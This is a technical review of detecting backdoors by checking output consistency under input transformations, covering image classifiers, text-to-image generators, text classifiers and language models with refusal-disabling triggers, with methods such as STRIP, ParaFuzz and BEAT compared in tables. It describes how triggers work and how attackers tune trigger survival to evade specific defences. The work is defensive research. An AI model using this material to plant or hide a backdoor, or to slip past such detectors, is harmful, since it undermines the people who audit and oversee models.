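The most literal way to compare two images is pixel by pixel. This works for two copies of the same photograph, but moving a boat slightly to the left changes thousands of pixels even though the image still matches the prompt just as well. Structural similarity compares brightness, contrast and local patterns in small regions. It is less sensitive to changes in lighting, but it still compares the same positions in both images, so two equally good pictures of boats on a lake can get a low similarity score.

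Image embeddings are less sensitive to layout, but they capture detail poorly. Shen, Shu and colleagues (2025) point out in *MetaLogic* that CLIP, a widely used model that embeds images and captions in the same space, struggles with fine distinctions and logical structure. A picture of two cats and a dog may have a similar embedding to a picture of a cat and two dogs.

The similarity of clean pictures also depends on the prompt. *ASemConsist* (2025) measured visual similarity on about 1,000 sets of prompts, with descriptions ranging from "a zebra" to a detailed account of a girl's age, build, hair and eyes. Vague descriptions tend to produce more varied pictures, so a detector that flags low agreement would raise more false alarms on them if it used the same threshold for every prompt.

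Another option is to have a language model write questions from the prompt, such as "Is there a boat?", and have a vision model answer them for each picture. Two pictures are the same if all the answers match. This definition is transitive and allows any layout, but it covers only what the questions ask about. If a trigger replaces the lake with Rick Astley, the answer to "Is there a boat?" exposes it. If the trigger adds a style or an extra object, all the answers may still be as expected, because the prompt doesn't mention the addition. An open question such as "What else is in the picture?" could catch it, but we would then need a way to decide whether two text replies are the same.

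The vision model's own inconsistency matters too. In *Robots in the City* (2026), two vision models chose between pairs of street scenes. They repeated their choice in 81% and 82% of trials when they saw the same pair again in the same positions, but in only 74% and 75% when the pictures swapped sides. Those choices were a matter of preference, and both models were much more consistent when one picture was the clear favourite, so they would probably be more consistent about whether a picture contains a boat.

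Shen and colleagues compare pictures with an object detector instead of questions. Two pictures match if they contain the same kinds of object in the same numbers and, where the prompt specifies positions, in the same arrangement. When they inspected samples of the reported mismatches, about 90% were genuine. They didn't check the pairs reported as matching, so it is unknown how often the method misses a difference.

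### When one prompt has many right outputs

Using this definition, Shen and colleagues ran a metamorphic test on two image generators with 800 pairs of logically equivalent prompts, such as "There is a cat and a dog" and "There is a dog and a cat". The pictures failed to match for 59% of pairs with Flux.dev and 71% with DALL-E 3. Flux.dev's mismatch rate was 21% on plain "and" prompts and up to 85% on some prompts that specified left and right.

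Shen and colleagues report no fixed seed and no control in which the same prompt ran twice, so some of these mismatches could come from a change of seed rather than the rewording.

They noticed a related problem with prompts such as "There is a cat or a dog". A perfect generator could draw a cat for one wording and a dog for the other. If it chose each animal half the time, half of all pairs would fail the test. The problem is worse with "There is no cat", because almost any picture without a cat is correct.

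Shen and colleagues tried to remove this freedom with prompts such as "a cat and a dog, or a dog and a cat", which allow only one set of animals. These prompts are so awkward that the generators sometimes wrote parts of them into the picture. Some of their other prompts still allow more than one set, because they amount to "It is not the case that there is no cat and no dog", which is true of a picture with only a cat.

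A more general solution is to compare distributions. The defender generates several outputs from each wording and asks whether outputs from different wordings differ more than outputs from the same wording do. Let $a$ be the average similarity between two outputs of the original prompt, $b$ the average for two outputs of the variant, and $c$ the average when one output comes from each. Then

$$\Delta = \frac{a+b}{2} - c.$$

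Two pictures score 1 if they show the same subject and 0 otherwise. If the generator draws cats and dogs equally often for both wordings, then $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all 0.5 and $\Delta$ is 0. A check that compared only one picture from each wording would report disagreement half the time. If the original prompt instead contains a trigger that always produces a picture of Rick Astley, and the rewording removes the trigger, then $a$ is 1, $b$ is 0.5 and $c$ is 0, so $\Delta$ is 0.75.

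If "same" is an equivalence relation, $\Delta$ is zero only when the two wordings produce every group of equivalent outputs equally often. With cosine similarity, $\Delta$ is also zero whenever the two wordings' average embeddings are equal, so it can miss a backdoor that changes the variety of the outputs but not their average. The method also takes a lot of computation, since five outputs per wording means ten generations and 45 comparisons for a single variant.

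Two studies of language models show why it matters to compare rewording a prompt with repeating it unchanged. Cho and colleagues included a control that left the input unchanged, and the outputs disagreed in 10% of tests. Translating the input into another language and back raised this to 16%, and paraphrasing to 17%. So more than half of the disagreement after a paraphrase could have come from running the model twice. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on H5N1* (2026) compared free-text answers to questions about bird flu. For 13 of 15 questions, GPT-5's answers to different wordings were slightly more alike than its answers to one repeated prompt. The difference was small, and appeared close to zero when measured with other embedding models, so rewording appears to have added no variation.

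### What pairing by seed fixes

Using the same seed for both wordings takes less compute. Suppose a generator picks a random number between 0 and 1 and draws a cat if it is below 0.50 and a dog otherwise. A harmless rewording moves the boundary to 0.53. If each wording gets its own random number, the animals differ about half the time. If both wordings use the same number, the animals differ only when it falls between 0.50 and 0.53, which happens for 3% of seeds.

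*Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that similar prompts with the same seed tend to produce pictures with similar poses, colours and composition, but not necessarily the same semantic details. Using the same seed therefore helps most with pixel and structural comparisons, which changes in layout affect most, but it doesn't guarantee that both pictures will contain the same number of boats.

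Relying on a single seed is also risky. *VisualPrompter* (2025) found that average semantic accuracy barely changed across five seeds, but an average over more than a thousand prompts can hide large differences between seeds on individual prompts, like those described earlier for prompts that ask for four objects. A defender checking one prompt would need to try both wordings with each of several seeds.

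Pairing is less useful for text. The seed fixes the random numbers that select each token, but once the two responses differ by one token, the later random numbers apply to different probabilities, so the benefit fades as the responses get longer. Some models also don't let the user set a seed.

Faghih and colleagues remove the randomness by always choosing the most probable token. This makes the result repeatable but shows only one of the responses the model might give. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a trivial rewording can still change which one is chosen, and with it the rest of the response.

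### How often clean models disagree with themselves

A clean model may give different answers when a question is reworded. How often this happens sets a minimum false-positive rate for any detector that treats such disagreement as suspicious. Faghih and colleagues measured this disagreement in 13 models, none with a known backdoor. A language model paraphrased each question, and two automatic filters removed paraphrases that seemed to change the meaning, leaving about eight per question on one of the maths benchmarks.

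The table gives results for two of the stronger models. "Any" is the share of questions where at least two wordings received different labels. "Majority" is the share where the answer to the original wording differed from the most common answer across the wordings.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1, any | GPT-4.1, majority | Qwen-3 32B, any | Qwen-3 32B, majority |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30% | 14% | 35% | 15% |
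| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 21% | 9% | 26% | 14% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 15% | 3% | 16% | 4% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 8% | 5% | 12% | 6% |

The "majority" columns are closer to what a detector would use, because a wording trigger in the original prompt should be missing from most of the paraphrases. Even so, a service running GPT-4.1 would wrongly stop about 1,400 of every 10,000 clean prompts like those in SimpleQA. The true rate of disagreement is probably higher, since GPT-4.1 got half of these questions wrong and the labels don't distinguish one wrong answer from another.

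Newer models are often more consistent, at least when the possible answers are restricted. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten moral dilemmas in two wordings each. Each model gave the same yes-or-no verdict for both wordings on nine or ten of the dilemmas. But with only ten pairs, the real rate of disagreement could be between almost zero and about 30%.

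Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, ran a larger test on a narrower task. Models chose between a guaranteed payment and a 50% chance of 20 tokens of play money, and the researchers estimated the payment at which each model was indifferent. They reworded the prompt in 37 ways. When they left out the most extreme fifth of the wordings, the estimate moved by less than 0.01 tokens for GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, and by 0.86 for Claude Opus 5.

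Claude Opus 5 also varied most when the wording stayed the same, with a standard deviation of 0.31. If each wording's estimate contained that much noise, the noise alone would spread the middle 80% of estimates over about 0.8 tokens, so rewording may have added little. The other three models were steady partly because they tended to calculate the expected value, which doesn't depend on the wording. Most requests to a language model don't involve such a calculation.

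Current models' responses to open-ended tasks vary considerably. *AlienBench* (2026), which scores responses for novelty, tested six wordings of one prompt. GPT-6 Astra's average score ranged from 2.1 to 5.1, and Claude Opus 5.5's from 3.8 to 6.6. Each new wording had only ten responses per model, so some of this variation is noise, and some wordings may have led to more unusual responses than others. But a detector would have the same problems, and it would usually have fewer than ten responses.

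Repeated questions about opinions fall in between. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), eight models gave inconsistent answers 13% of the time on average, from 5% for Claude Opus 5 to 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. When the researchers reworded a personality-style questionnaire, the average scores hardly changed. But individual answers can shift in opposite directions without changing the average, and a detector that screens prompts has to work from individual answers.

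These differences suggest using clean prompts to set a separate threshold for each model and type of task, because a threshold that suits school maths would block far too many requests for stories.

### When the paraphrase changes the question

Some apparent inconsistency comes from paraphrases that change a question's meaning. Faghih and colleagues had people check about 1,250 pairs of questions that had passed the automatic filters. The people agreed that 92% of the GSM8K pairs and 98% of the TruthfulQA pairs were equivalent.

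An 8% error rate adds up because a consistency check uses several paraphrases. If errors were independent, a set of eight would contain at least one changed question 47% of the time. Errors probably cluster on awkward questions, and many don't affect the answer, but they could still account for a good part of the figures in the "any" columns above.

Adding GPT-5 as a second judge raised agreement with humans on GSM8K to about 98%. GPT-4.1's "majority" disagreement fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, and GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 2.7% to 1.4%, while GPT-3.5's stayed near 13%. This stricter filtering therefore removed a third to a half of the measured inconsistency for the stronger models on this benchmark. Faghih and colleagues conclude that it leaves their findings unchanged, which is true of the overall pattern.

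A newer paraphraser with detailed instructions had a similar error rate. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 prompts about choosing what to protect in an emergency. The model's instructions listed what to preserve, including every number and the order of the options. Two judges checked each rewrite, and 23 of the 285, or 8%, failed. On the remaining 262, the four models tested showed no reliable change in behaviour.

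Cho and colleagues saw the consequences on a larger scale, in 561,267 tests of the three models with 36 metamorphic relations. The models violated the expected relation in 18% of the tests, but when the researchers inspected a sample of over 900 violations by hand, only 62% were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a transformation that changed the input too much or too little. For example, one meant to add a spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul". *LLMORPH* (2026), a paper on the same testing tool, reports false alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

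Repeating the test doesn't reliably remove these errors. Cho and colleagues ran each test that produced a violation ten times in total. Of the false alarms caused by a faulty transformation, 46% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults. Rerunning the model doesn't fix a bad paraphrase, so a defender who kept only the most persistent disagreements would end up with a higher share of false alarms. The defender needs to check the paraphrases before giving them to the model.

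## Does a backdoor make outputs agree less, or more?

Since clean models disagree with themselves to some extent, a consistency check has to look for unusually high or low agreement. Researchers have made opposite assumptions about which one a backdoor causes. Agreement falls if a variant breaks the trigger, because the backdoor switches off and the output changes. But if the trigger survives while everything around it changes, the target keeps appearing and agreement rises.

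Both ideas come from work on image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label such as "truck". The variants are altered copies of the picture. Two labels either match or differ, so researchers can study whether a backdoor makes outputs agree less or more without first defining "the same".

### When the trigger survives

In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a model to read handwritten digits. Their training data included 600 images with a small square in the bottom right corner, all labelled 7. The model correctly identified 98.86% of digits without the square. When the square was present, it labelled 99.86% of digits as 7.

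They then took an 8 and blended it with a 5, a 3, a 0 and another 7, like laying one transparency over another. Without the square, the model gave quite different answers for the four blends. With the square, it answered 7 every time. STRIP turns this into a test:

1. Blend the incoming picture with each of 100 clean pictures chosen at random.
2. For each blend, calculate the entropy of the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible labels.
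3. Average the 100 entropies.
4. Flag the picture if the average is below a boundary.

A blend contributes 1 bit if the model assigns a 50% probability to 3 and 50% to 8, but only 0.08 bits if it assigns 99% to 7 and 1% to one other label.

This measures how uncertain the model's prediction is for each blend, not whether the blends get different labels. A model that confidently labelled four blends 5, 3, 0 and 7 would score zero, as would one that labelled them all 7. The method works because predictions for a mixture of two clean pictures are usually uncertain.

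The defender sets the boundary using only clean pictures, by fitting a bell curve to their scores and choosing a false positive rate. For the digits, clean scores averaged 0.196, and a 1% false positive rate gave a boundary of 0.026. At that boundary, STRIP missed 1.85% of the digits with the square. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, clean scores averaged about 1, and STRIP caught all 2,000 triggered pictures at the same false positive rate.

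These triggers worked on any picture. Gao, Xu and colleagues also tried one that worked on only seven of the ten classes. It succeeded on 98% of pictures from those classes, but on only 20% of ships and 12% of trucks. They concluded that STRIP couldn't reliably detect this attack unless the defender already had some triggered examples.

### Brighter pictures and altered models

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, also look for too much agreement, but they need only the model's labels. They make five copies of an image by multiplying every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, capping the result at the maximum. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.1 becomes 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, while a pixel at 0.4 becomes 1 in all five copies. The score is the fraction of copies that keep the original label, so four out of five gives 0.8.

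Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP averaged an AUROC of 93%, compared with 76% for STRIP. Most of the gap came from two attacks without a fixed patch. One slightly warps the whole picture, and the other adds a nearly invisible pattern that differs for each picture. STRIP scored 47.5% and 49.8% on these, about the same as guessing, while SCALE-UP scored 91.8% and 94.5%.

Brightening can also destroy a trigger. As Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *IBD-PSC*, a white square disappears once the pixels around it turn white. Their method alters the model instead of the picture. It multiplies by 1.5 the parameters in some of the model's batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. It makes five altered models, each with one more rescaled layer than the last, and averages their confidence in the original label. If the average is above 0.9, it flags the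 picture as suspicious.

In one test, the attack generated a different trigger for each picture. SCALE-UP's AUROC was 32%, so triggered pictures tended to be less stable under brightening than clean ones. IBD-PSC reached 99%, but it requires access to the model's parameters.

### When a variant breaks the trigger

*Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) studied BadNets, an attack that stamps the same small patch in the same place on every picture. Moving the patch by two or three pixels cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. Flipping the picture cut it to about 1%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than one percentage point. A defender who compared the labels before and after the flip would therefore find less agreement on triggered pictures than on clean ones.

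Flipping the picture did not weaken another attack, whose success rate was 95.6% before and 95.7% after. One would expect this from a trigger that looks the same in a mirror. Shrinking the picture slightly and padding the edges cut the success rate to 3.7%.

Chen, Wu and Wang (2022), in *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples*, used this fragility to build a defence. They train a model on a suspect dataset, then rotate and shift each picture and measure how much the model's internal representation of it changes. They treat the 5% of pictures whose representations change most as poisoned and the 20% whose representations change least as clean, then use both groups to remove the backdoor. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, this reduced average attack success from 97% to 0.3% and left accuracy almost unchanged. But because the 5% share is fixed, the method would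 also label 5% of a clean dataset as poisoned.

Both kinds of detector have been tested on BadNets, and both detect it. Blending leaves the trigger patch in the position used in training, so the model keeps predicting the attacker's target label. Rotating or flipping the image moves the patch, so the model stops predicting that label. Whether agreement rises or falls therefore depends on the transformation as well as the attack.

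The direction can also depend on the model, so a defender who has checked it on one model could still get it wrong on another. In *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) ran STRIP against an attack that gives each picture its own trigger. On the same 200-class set of photographs, STRIP's AUROC was 42% with one type of network and 94% with another. On CIFAR-10, they measured 28% for this attack, while Hou and colleagues measured 96% using a closely related network.

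### How agreement depends on the trigger's survival

A simple model shows how both assumptions can be right. It is only an illustration, and the similarity values in it are invented.

Suppose a defender makes several variants of a triggered input, and each one keeps the trigger working with probability $p$, independently of the others. Let $a$ now stand for the average similarity of two outputs that both contain the target, $b$ for that of two normal outputs, and $c$ for that of one output of each kind. Both variants in a pair keep the trigger with probability $p^2$, both lose it with probability $(1-p)^2$, and only one keeps it with probability $2p(1-p)$. The expected agreement is therefore

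$$E = p^2a + (1-p)^2b + 2p(1-p)c.$$

Let $a$ = 0.95, $b$ = 0.6 and $c$ = 0.2. The agreement between variants of a clean input is 0.6. The last column of the table shows the agreement between each variant's output and the output of the original triggered input, which is $pa + (1-p)c$.

| Chance that a variant keeps the trigger | Agreement among variants | Agreement with the original output |
|---:|---:|---:|
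| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Agreement among the variants starts well above the clean level, drops below it and then returns to it. Setting $E$ equal to $b$ gives the crossing point:

$$p = \frac{2(b-c)}{a+b-2c} = \frac{0.8}{1.15} \approx 0.70.$$

If $p$ is 0.5, a detector that flags high agreement rates the triggered input as less suspicious than a clean one. Over many inputs, this produces an AUROC well below 50%, like some of UFID's results on image generators.

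When $p$ is 0, every variant has lost the trigger, so the variants agree with one another exactly as clean ones do. The defender therefore can't detect a backdoor using a transformation that always disables it unless they also compare the variants with the original output. Agreement with the original crosses the clean level when $p$ is about 0.53. Between 0.53 and 0.70, one of the two agreement scores is above the clean level and the other is below it. Using both scores covers most of the values of $p$ at which one alone would miss the backdoor, but when $p$ is about 0.61, both are within roughly 0.06 of the clean level.

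Attackers can influence $p$. Li, Zhai and colleagues raised it by randomly transforming the poisoned pictures during training, which let the attack get past their own flipping defence. Guo and colleagues lowered it by training a model to label triggered pictures correctly when they were brightened. This cut SCALE-UP's AUROC to 47%, but it also made the attack much easier to disable with small amounts of random noise.

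The effect on agreement also depends on the backdoor's target. The high value of $a$ in the example suits a backdoor that always produces the same picture. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that a fixed-picture target kept an image generator's outputs similar when the prompt changed, but a target that only replaced one object let them vary widely. For a target of the second kind, suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 0.6 and $c$ is 0.5, because most of the picture still follows the prompt. Agreement among the variants then never rises above the clean level and falls no lower than 0.55, so the defender has little to detect whether they look for higher or lower agreement.

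### Looking at the spread instead of the mean

Near the crossing point, making more variants can make detection worse. Suppose $p$ is 0.7 and the defender makes four variants. All four keep the trigger 24% of the time, and the mean score is then 0.95. Only one or two keep it another 34% of the time, and the mean is then about 0.4. A defender who flagged both unusually high and low scores would catch these cases, which make up 58% of the total. With 100 variants, the mean would nearly always be close to 0.6, and no threshold on it would separate triggered inputs from clean ones.

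The scores of individual pairs still differ. If seven of ten variants keep the trigger, 21 of the 45 pairs score about 0.95, another 21 score about 0.2, and the remaining three score about 0.6. For a clean input, all 45 pairs would score about 0.6.

Liu and colleagues use this kind of unevenness in a detector called TeCo. They apply 15 kinds of image corruption, such as random noise, at five levels of severity. For each kind, they record the level at which the picture's label first changes, or 6 if it never does. The picture's score is the standard deviation of these levels. They found that a trigger often survives some corruptions and fails under others, while clean pictures tend to fail at similar levels.

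For example, the predicted label for a clean picture might change at levels 3, 3, 4 and 3 under four corruptions, and the label for a triggered picture at levels 6, 1, 6 and 1. The means are close (3.25 and 3.5), but the standard deviations are 0.4 and 2.5.

TeCo had an average AUROC of 94% across seven attacks and several datasets and networks. Its results varied much less between attacks than STRIP's did. However, it needs up to 75 extra queries for each picture. Setting the threshold also remained difficult, and a single threshold for all attacks gave an average accuracy of about 79%.

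### Flagging departures in either direction

A defender who doesn't know $p$ can avoid choosing a direction. The simplest way is to score a set of clean inputs, find the range that contains the middle 95% of their scores, and flag any input whose score falls outside it.

In the example above, suppose clean scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The normal range is then about 0.50 to 0.70. The average score for triggered inputs is above this range when $p$ is over 0.80, and below it when $p$ is between 0.16 and 0.54. A detector that flagged only high scores would miss the second group.

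Checking for both low and high scores makes the detector less sensitive to high ones. With the same 5% false positive rate, a detector that flagged only high scores could put its threshold at 0.68 and catch an input that scored 0.69, which the two-sided detector would let through. A two-sided check also needs agreement among clean outputs to vary fairly little. If the standard deviation were 0.08, the normal range would be 0.44 to 0.76, and average agreement among triggered variants would never fall below that range, since the lowest it reaches is 0.46.

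The cross-attention detector from Li, Li and colleagues, called SET, applies the two-sided idea to many measurements at once. Write $\lambda$ for the factor by which it scales the attention scores. When $\lambda$ is close to 1, they show that the response moves on average by approximately

$$D(\lambda) \approx \Gamma(\lambda-1)^2,$$

where $\Gamma$ has one value for clean prompts and another for triggered ones. If the two values differ, so does the average movement, but which is larger depends on the attack. The theorem doesn't prove that the values differ, and it covers only values of $\lambda$ close to 1, while the factors SET uses are far from 1. The evidence that the method works is therefore experimental.

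SET collects the movements for each prompt into a list, with one entry for each combination of factor, layer and denoising step. A small neural network turns the list into a point. SET uses clean prompts to find a central point and learn a radius that encloses most of the clean prompts' points. It flags any new prompt whose point falls outside that radius. Because SET considers only the distance from the centre, it can flag a prompt whose response is unusually small or unusually large.

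Learning where to put the boundary is still hard. On the attack triggered by sentence syntax, SET's AUROC was 92.9%, but its accuracy with the learned radius was only 64.9%, where guessing would give 50%. Adding clean prompts doesn't necessarily help, because more varied examples can widen the region that counts as normal. Li, Li and colleagues chose the number of clean prompts by testing against known attacks, which a defender facing an unknown backdoor can't do.

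## Which transformations have been tried on text, and what did they find?

A defender can change text by as little as deleting a word or as much as rewriting the whole passage, which might still count as harmless, but text has no equivalent of brightening a picture. Researchers first tried deletion and rewriting on text classifiers, whose labels are easy to compare. This early work shows which transformations break which triggers, but not whether a defender can compare two pieces of free text well enough to notice that a trigger has broken.

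### Deleting words from a classifier's input

Many text triggers are rare strings such as "cf", which make a sentence read oddly. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, look for them by measuring fluency. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and perplexity combines these into one number for the sentence:

$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})}\right)^{1/m}.$$

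If every word had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. Odd words have low probabilities and push it up.

ONION deletes one word at a time. In the notation of *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023), word *i* has the suspicion score $f_i = p_0 - p_i$, where $p_0$ is the perplexity of the full sentence and $p_i$ is the perplexity without that word. Suppose "the cf film was great" has a perplexity of 400, which falls to 90 without "cf" and to 380 without "great". The scores are 310 and 20, so ONION removes "cf" and passes the rest to the classifier.

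Qi and colleagues tested ONION on two kinds of classifier against five attacks. ONION calculates perplexities with GPT-2, a small language model, and does not use the suspect model's responses. It is therefore an input check rather than a consistency check, but later researchers have used it as a baseline for both kinds of check.

### Searching for a paraphrase that breaks the trigger

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ParaFuzz*, compare the classifier's label before and after a paraphrase. A clean text should keep its label, while a triggered one should get its true label back once the trigger has gone. But when they simply asked ChatGPT to paraphrase, it often changed a few words and left the trigger in place. It kept an inserted word, an archaic "Bible" style, and a sentence structure that served as a trigger. So they search for a better prompt, borrowing from fuzzing, a way of testing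 software with many mutated inputs:

1. Use an existing tool to find a string that pushes clean texts into the wrong class. Add it to clean texts and keep those that fool the classifier. These stand in for triggered inputs.
2. Write some starting prompts of the form "Paraphrase these sentences and make them...", each ending in a different style.
3. Paraphrase the stand-ins and some clean texts with each prompt. Score the prompt by how well a change of label separates the two groups.
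4. Take the best prompt and create variations that keep its key words, copy its structure or change words at random.
5. Keep a variation if it beats the best score so far or catches a stand-in that every earlier prompt missed. Repeat from step 4 until the score is high enough.

The prompts that worked best tend to impose a strong style. For instance, "Gossiping like a school girl" removes the "Bible" trigger by replacing archaic vocabulary and long sentences with modern words and simple sentences.

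The table compares ParaFuzz with ONION. Precision is the share of flagged texts that contain a trigger, and recall is the detection rate. The first row averages results for 24 models, each tested on about 200 clean and 200 triggered texts.

| Trigger | Classifier's task | ONION: precision / recall | ParaFuzz: precision / recall |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Characters, words or phrases | Product reviews | 93% / 76% | 94% / 88% |
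| One rare word | Film reviews | 99% / 90% | 97% / 90% |
| Writing style | Film reviews | 53% / 63% | 91% / 88% |
| Sentence structure | News topics | 69% / 6% | 94% / 66% |

If the tests had equal numbers of clean and triggered texts, ParaFuzz's false positive rate was about 6% in the first row, 9% for style and 4% for sentence structure. Its precision would be far lower on a service where triggers are rare.

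Deleting words fails to detect triggers based on sentence structure because no single word carries the trigger. The text version of STRIP, the blending detector from the previous section, replaces words and looks for predictions that stay unusually certain. It caught only 6% of the structural triggers and 8% of the stylistic ones. STRIP works only if the trigger survives the replacements, and replacing words can damage a trigger spread over a whole sentence.

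It is less clear how much the search adds. For the 24 models, Yan, Zhang and colleagues used a starting prompt, "sound like a young girl", that already worked well. They tested the search on only one model, where it found good prompts from all three starting prompts. But in that test the search could use 50 texts containing the real trigger, which a defender wouldn't have. All the triggers were wording triggers, because the method assumes that a trigger doesn't affect the text's meaning.

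### The same tests on free text

Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) extended both transformations to text generators in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation*. They trained small models to translate English into German or to reply to lines of film dialogue. The backdoor's target output was one fixed malicious sentence in translation and any offensive reply in dialogue.

Their deletion test removes each word of the input in turn, generates a new output each time and measures how far its meaning has moved from the original output. The measure, BERTScore, matches the words of one text to the closest words of the other using embeddings. The input's score is the largest change that any single deletion causes:

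$$\text{Score}(x) = \max_i \, \text{Dis}\big(f(x),\, f(x \setminus x_i)\big).$$

Here $f$ is the suspect model and $x \setminus x_i$ is the input without word *i*. The paraphrase test rewrites the whole input once and compares the two outputs in the same way. A common rewriting method is back-translation (translating the text into another language and back).

The next table gives detection rates followed by false positive rates. The translation test set has 3,003 clean inputs and 3,003 triggered ones, and the dialogue test set has 2,000 of each.

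| Trigger | Translation, deletion | Translation, paraphrase | Dialogue, deletion | Dialogue, paraphrase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Inserted rare word | 98% / 4% | 98% / 3% | 96% / 21% | 93% / 18% |
| Sentence structure | 57% / 38% | 95% / 5% | 61% / 34% | 83% / 15% |
| Choice of synonyms | 65% / 28% | 82% / 19% | 68% / 34% | 80% / 25% |
| No added trigger | 52% / 48% | 72% / 35% | 52% / 45% | 69% / 28% |

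In the last attack, the attacker trains the model on ordinary sentences close in meaning to the ones they want it to mishandle, and adds nothing to the input. Deletion is almost useless here because it flags clean inputs nearly as often as attacked ones.

Both tests detect an inserted word in dialogue about as well as in translation, but they raise five or six times as many false alarms in dialogue, because reasonable replies to a question vary much more in meaning than translations of a sentence. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a clean dialogue model that answered "David" to "what 's your name?" and "John" to "what is your name?". Both replies are reasonable, but the difference in meaning makes the question look triggered.

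Input length probably matters too. Clean inputs average 26 words in translation but only 6 in dialogue, so deleting one word removes a sixth of a typical line of dialogue and can easily change its meaning. Taking the maximum makes this worse, because one such deletion is enough to cause a false alarm.

A defender might do worse than the table suggests. Sun and colleagues tuned the threshold on development data, and their benchmark's development data includes triggered examples. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would have only clean examples.

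### Asking whether the output fits the input

Their solution to the "David" and "John" problem is to compare how well each output fits its own input. They train a second model on clean data to work backwards, predicting the input from the output. If $y$ is the output for input $x$, and $y'$ is the output for the changed input $x'$, the score is

$$\text{Score}(x) = \frac{1}{|x|}\,\big|\log p(x\mid y) - \log p(x'\mid y')\big|,$$

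where $|x|$ is the input's length. Suppose the log-probability of a six-word question is −9.0 given "David", and that of its rewording is −9.6 given "John". The score is 0.6/6 = 0.1. If the first reply had been an insult with a log-probability of −21, the score would have been 1.9.

On the two test sets in the table, this method flagged 2% to 5% of clean inputs for the first three triggers and 14% to 17% for the attack without an added trigger. Its detection rate was 86% to 98%, except for a reported 3% for sentence structure in dialogue. That figure is probably a misprint for 93%, because the defended model rarely produced the target in the same test.

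The improvement depends on having a reference model of normal replies, which is easy to build for film dialogue but harder for a general assistant. A malicious reply that suits the question, such as a plausible recommendation for the wrong product, might also go undetected.

### Adding a question with a known answer

A defender testing a general assistant can avoid judging open-ended replies by adding a question whose normal answer is already known. *Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for backdoors that switch off a model's refusals. Such a model normally declines harmful requests but complies when they contain the trigger. The defender has no fixed target output to look for, because the harmful answer depends on the request.

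Their detector, BEAT, puts a harmful request of its own, the probe, in front of the user's prompt. If the prompt is clean, the model should still refuse the probe. If it contains the trigger, the model becomes more likely to comply. The procedure is:

1. Send ten harmful requests to the model several times each, and choose the one that gets the most consistent responses, which should be refusals.
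2. Collect the first ten words of ten responses to this probe alone. These can serve for every later check.
3. Add the user's prompt after the probe and collect ten more openings.
4. Convert all twenty into embeddings and measure the distance between the two sets.
5. Flag the prompt if the distance exceeds a threshold.

The distance in step 4 is the earth mover's distance. With ten responses in each set, it is calculated by pairing each response in one set with one in the other so that the total cosine distance is as small as possible, then taking the average. For example, the probe alone might get ten refusals, while the probe with a prompt added gets three refusals and seven compliant answers. If the cosine distance is 0 between two refusals and 0.8 between a refusal and a compliant answer, the earth mover's distance is 0.56.

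Yi and colleagues compared BEAT with ONION and with the deletion and paraphrase tests from Sun and colleagues, using back-translation for the paraphrases. They fine-tuned backdoors into Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, using a word, a phrase or a longer text as the trigger. They also used five Llama-2-7B models that other researchers had backdoored through the human-feedback stage of training. Each test had 100 triggered requests from either AdvBench or MaliciousInstruct. Each cell below gives the average AUROC, then the detection rate at a 5% false positive rate.

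| Backdoored models and requests | ONION | Deletion | Paraphrase | BEAT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuned, AdvBench | 85% / 46% | 84% / 37% | 87% / 49% | 99.7% / 100% |
| Fine-tuned, MaliciousInstruct | 78% / 49% | 76% / 26% | 90% / 38% | 99.6% / 100% |
| Human feedback, AdvBench | 89% / 62% | 83% / 20% | 81% / 31% | 99.6% / 100% |
| Human feedback, MaliciousInstruct | 78% / 48% | 89% / 30% | 96% / 76% | 99.6% / 100% |

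A detector with a respectable AUROC can still be useless in practice. On Mistral with the phrase trigger and MaliciousInstruct, paraphrasing had an AUROC of 88% but caught none of the triggered requests at a 5% false positive rate. Some clean prompts must have changed more after paraphrasing than any triggered one did.

Yi and colleagues suggest that deletion fails because it can't remove a trigger longer than one word. The Llama-3.1 results on AdvBench fit this, since the AUROC fell from 92% for the single-word trigger to 73% for the longest. But on GPT-3.5-turbo it rose from 86% to 98%, so trigger length can't be the whole explanation. The paraphrase results vary just as much between models.

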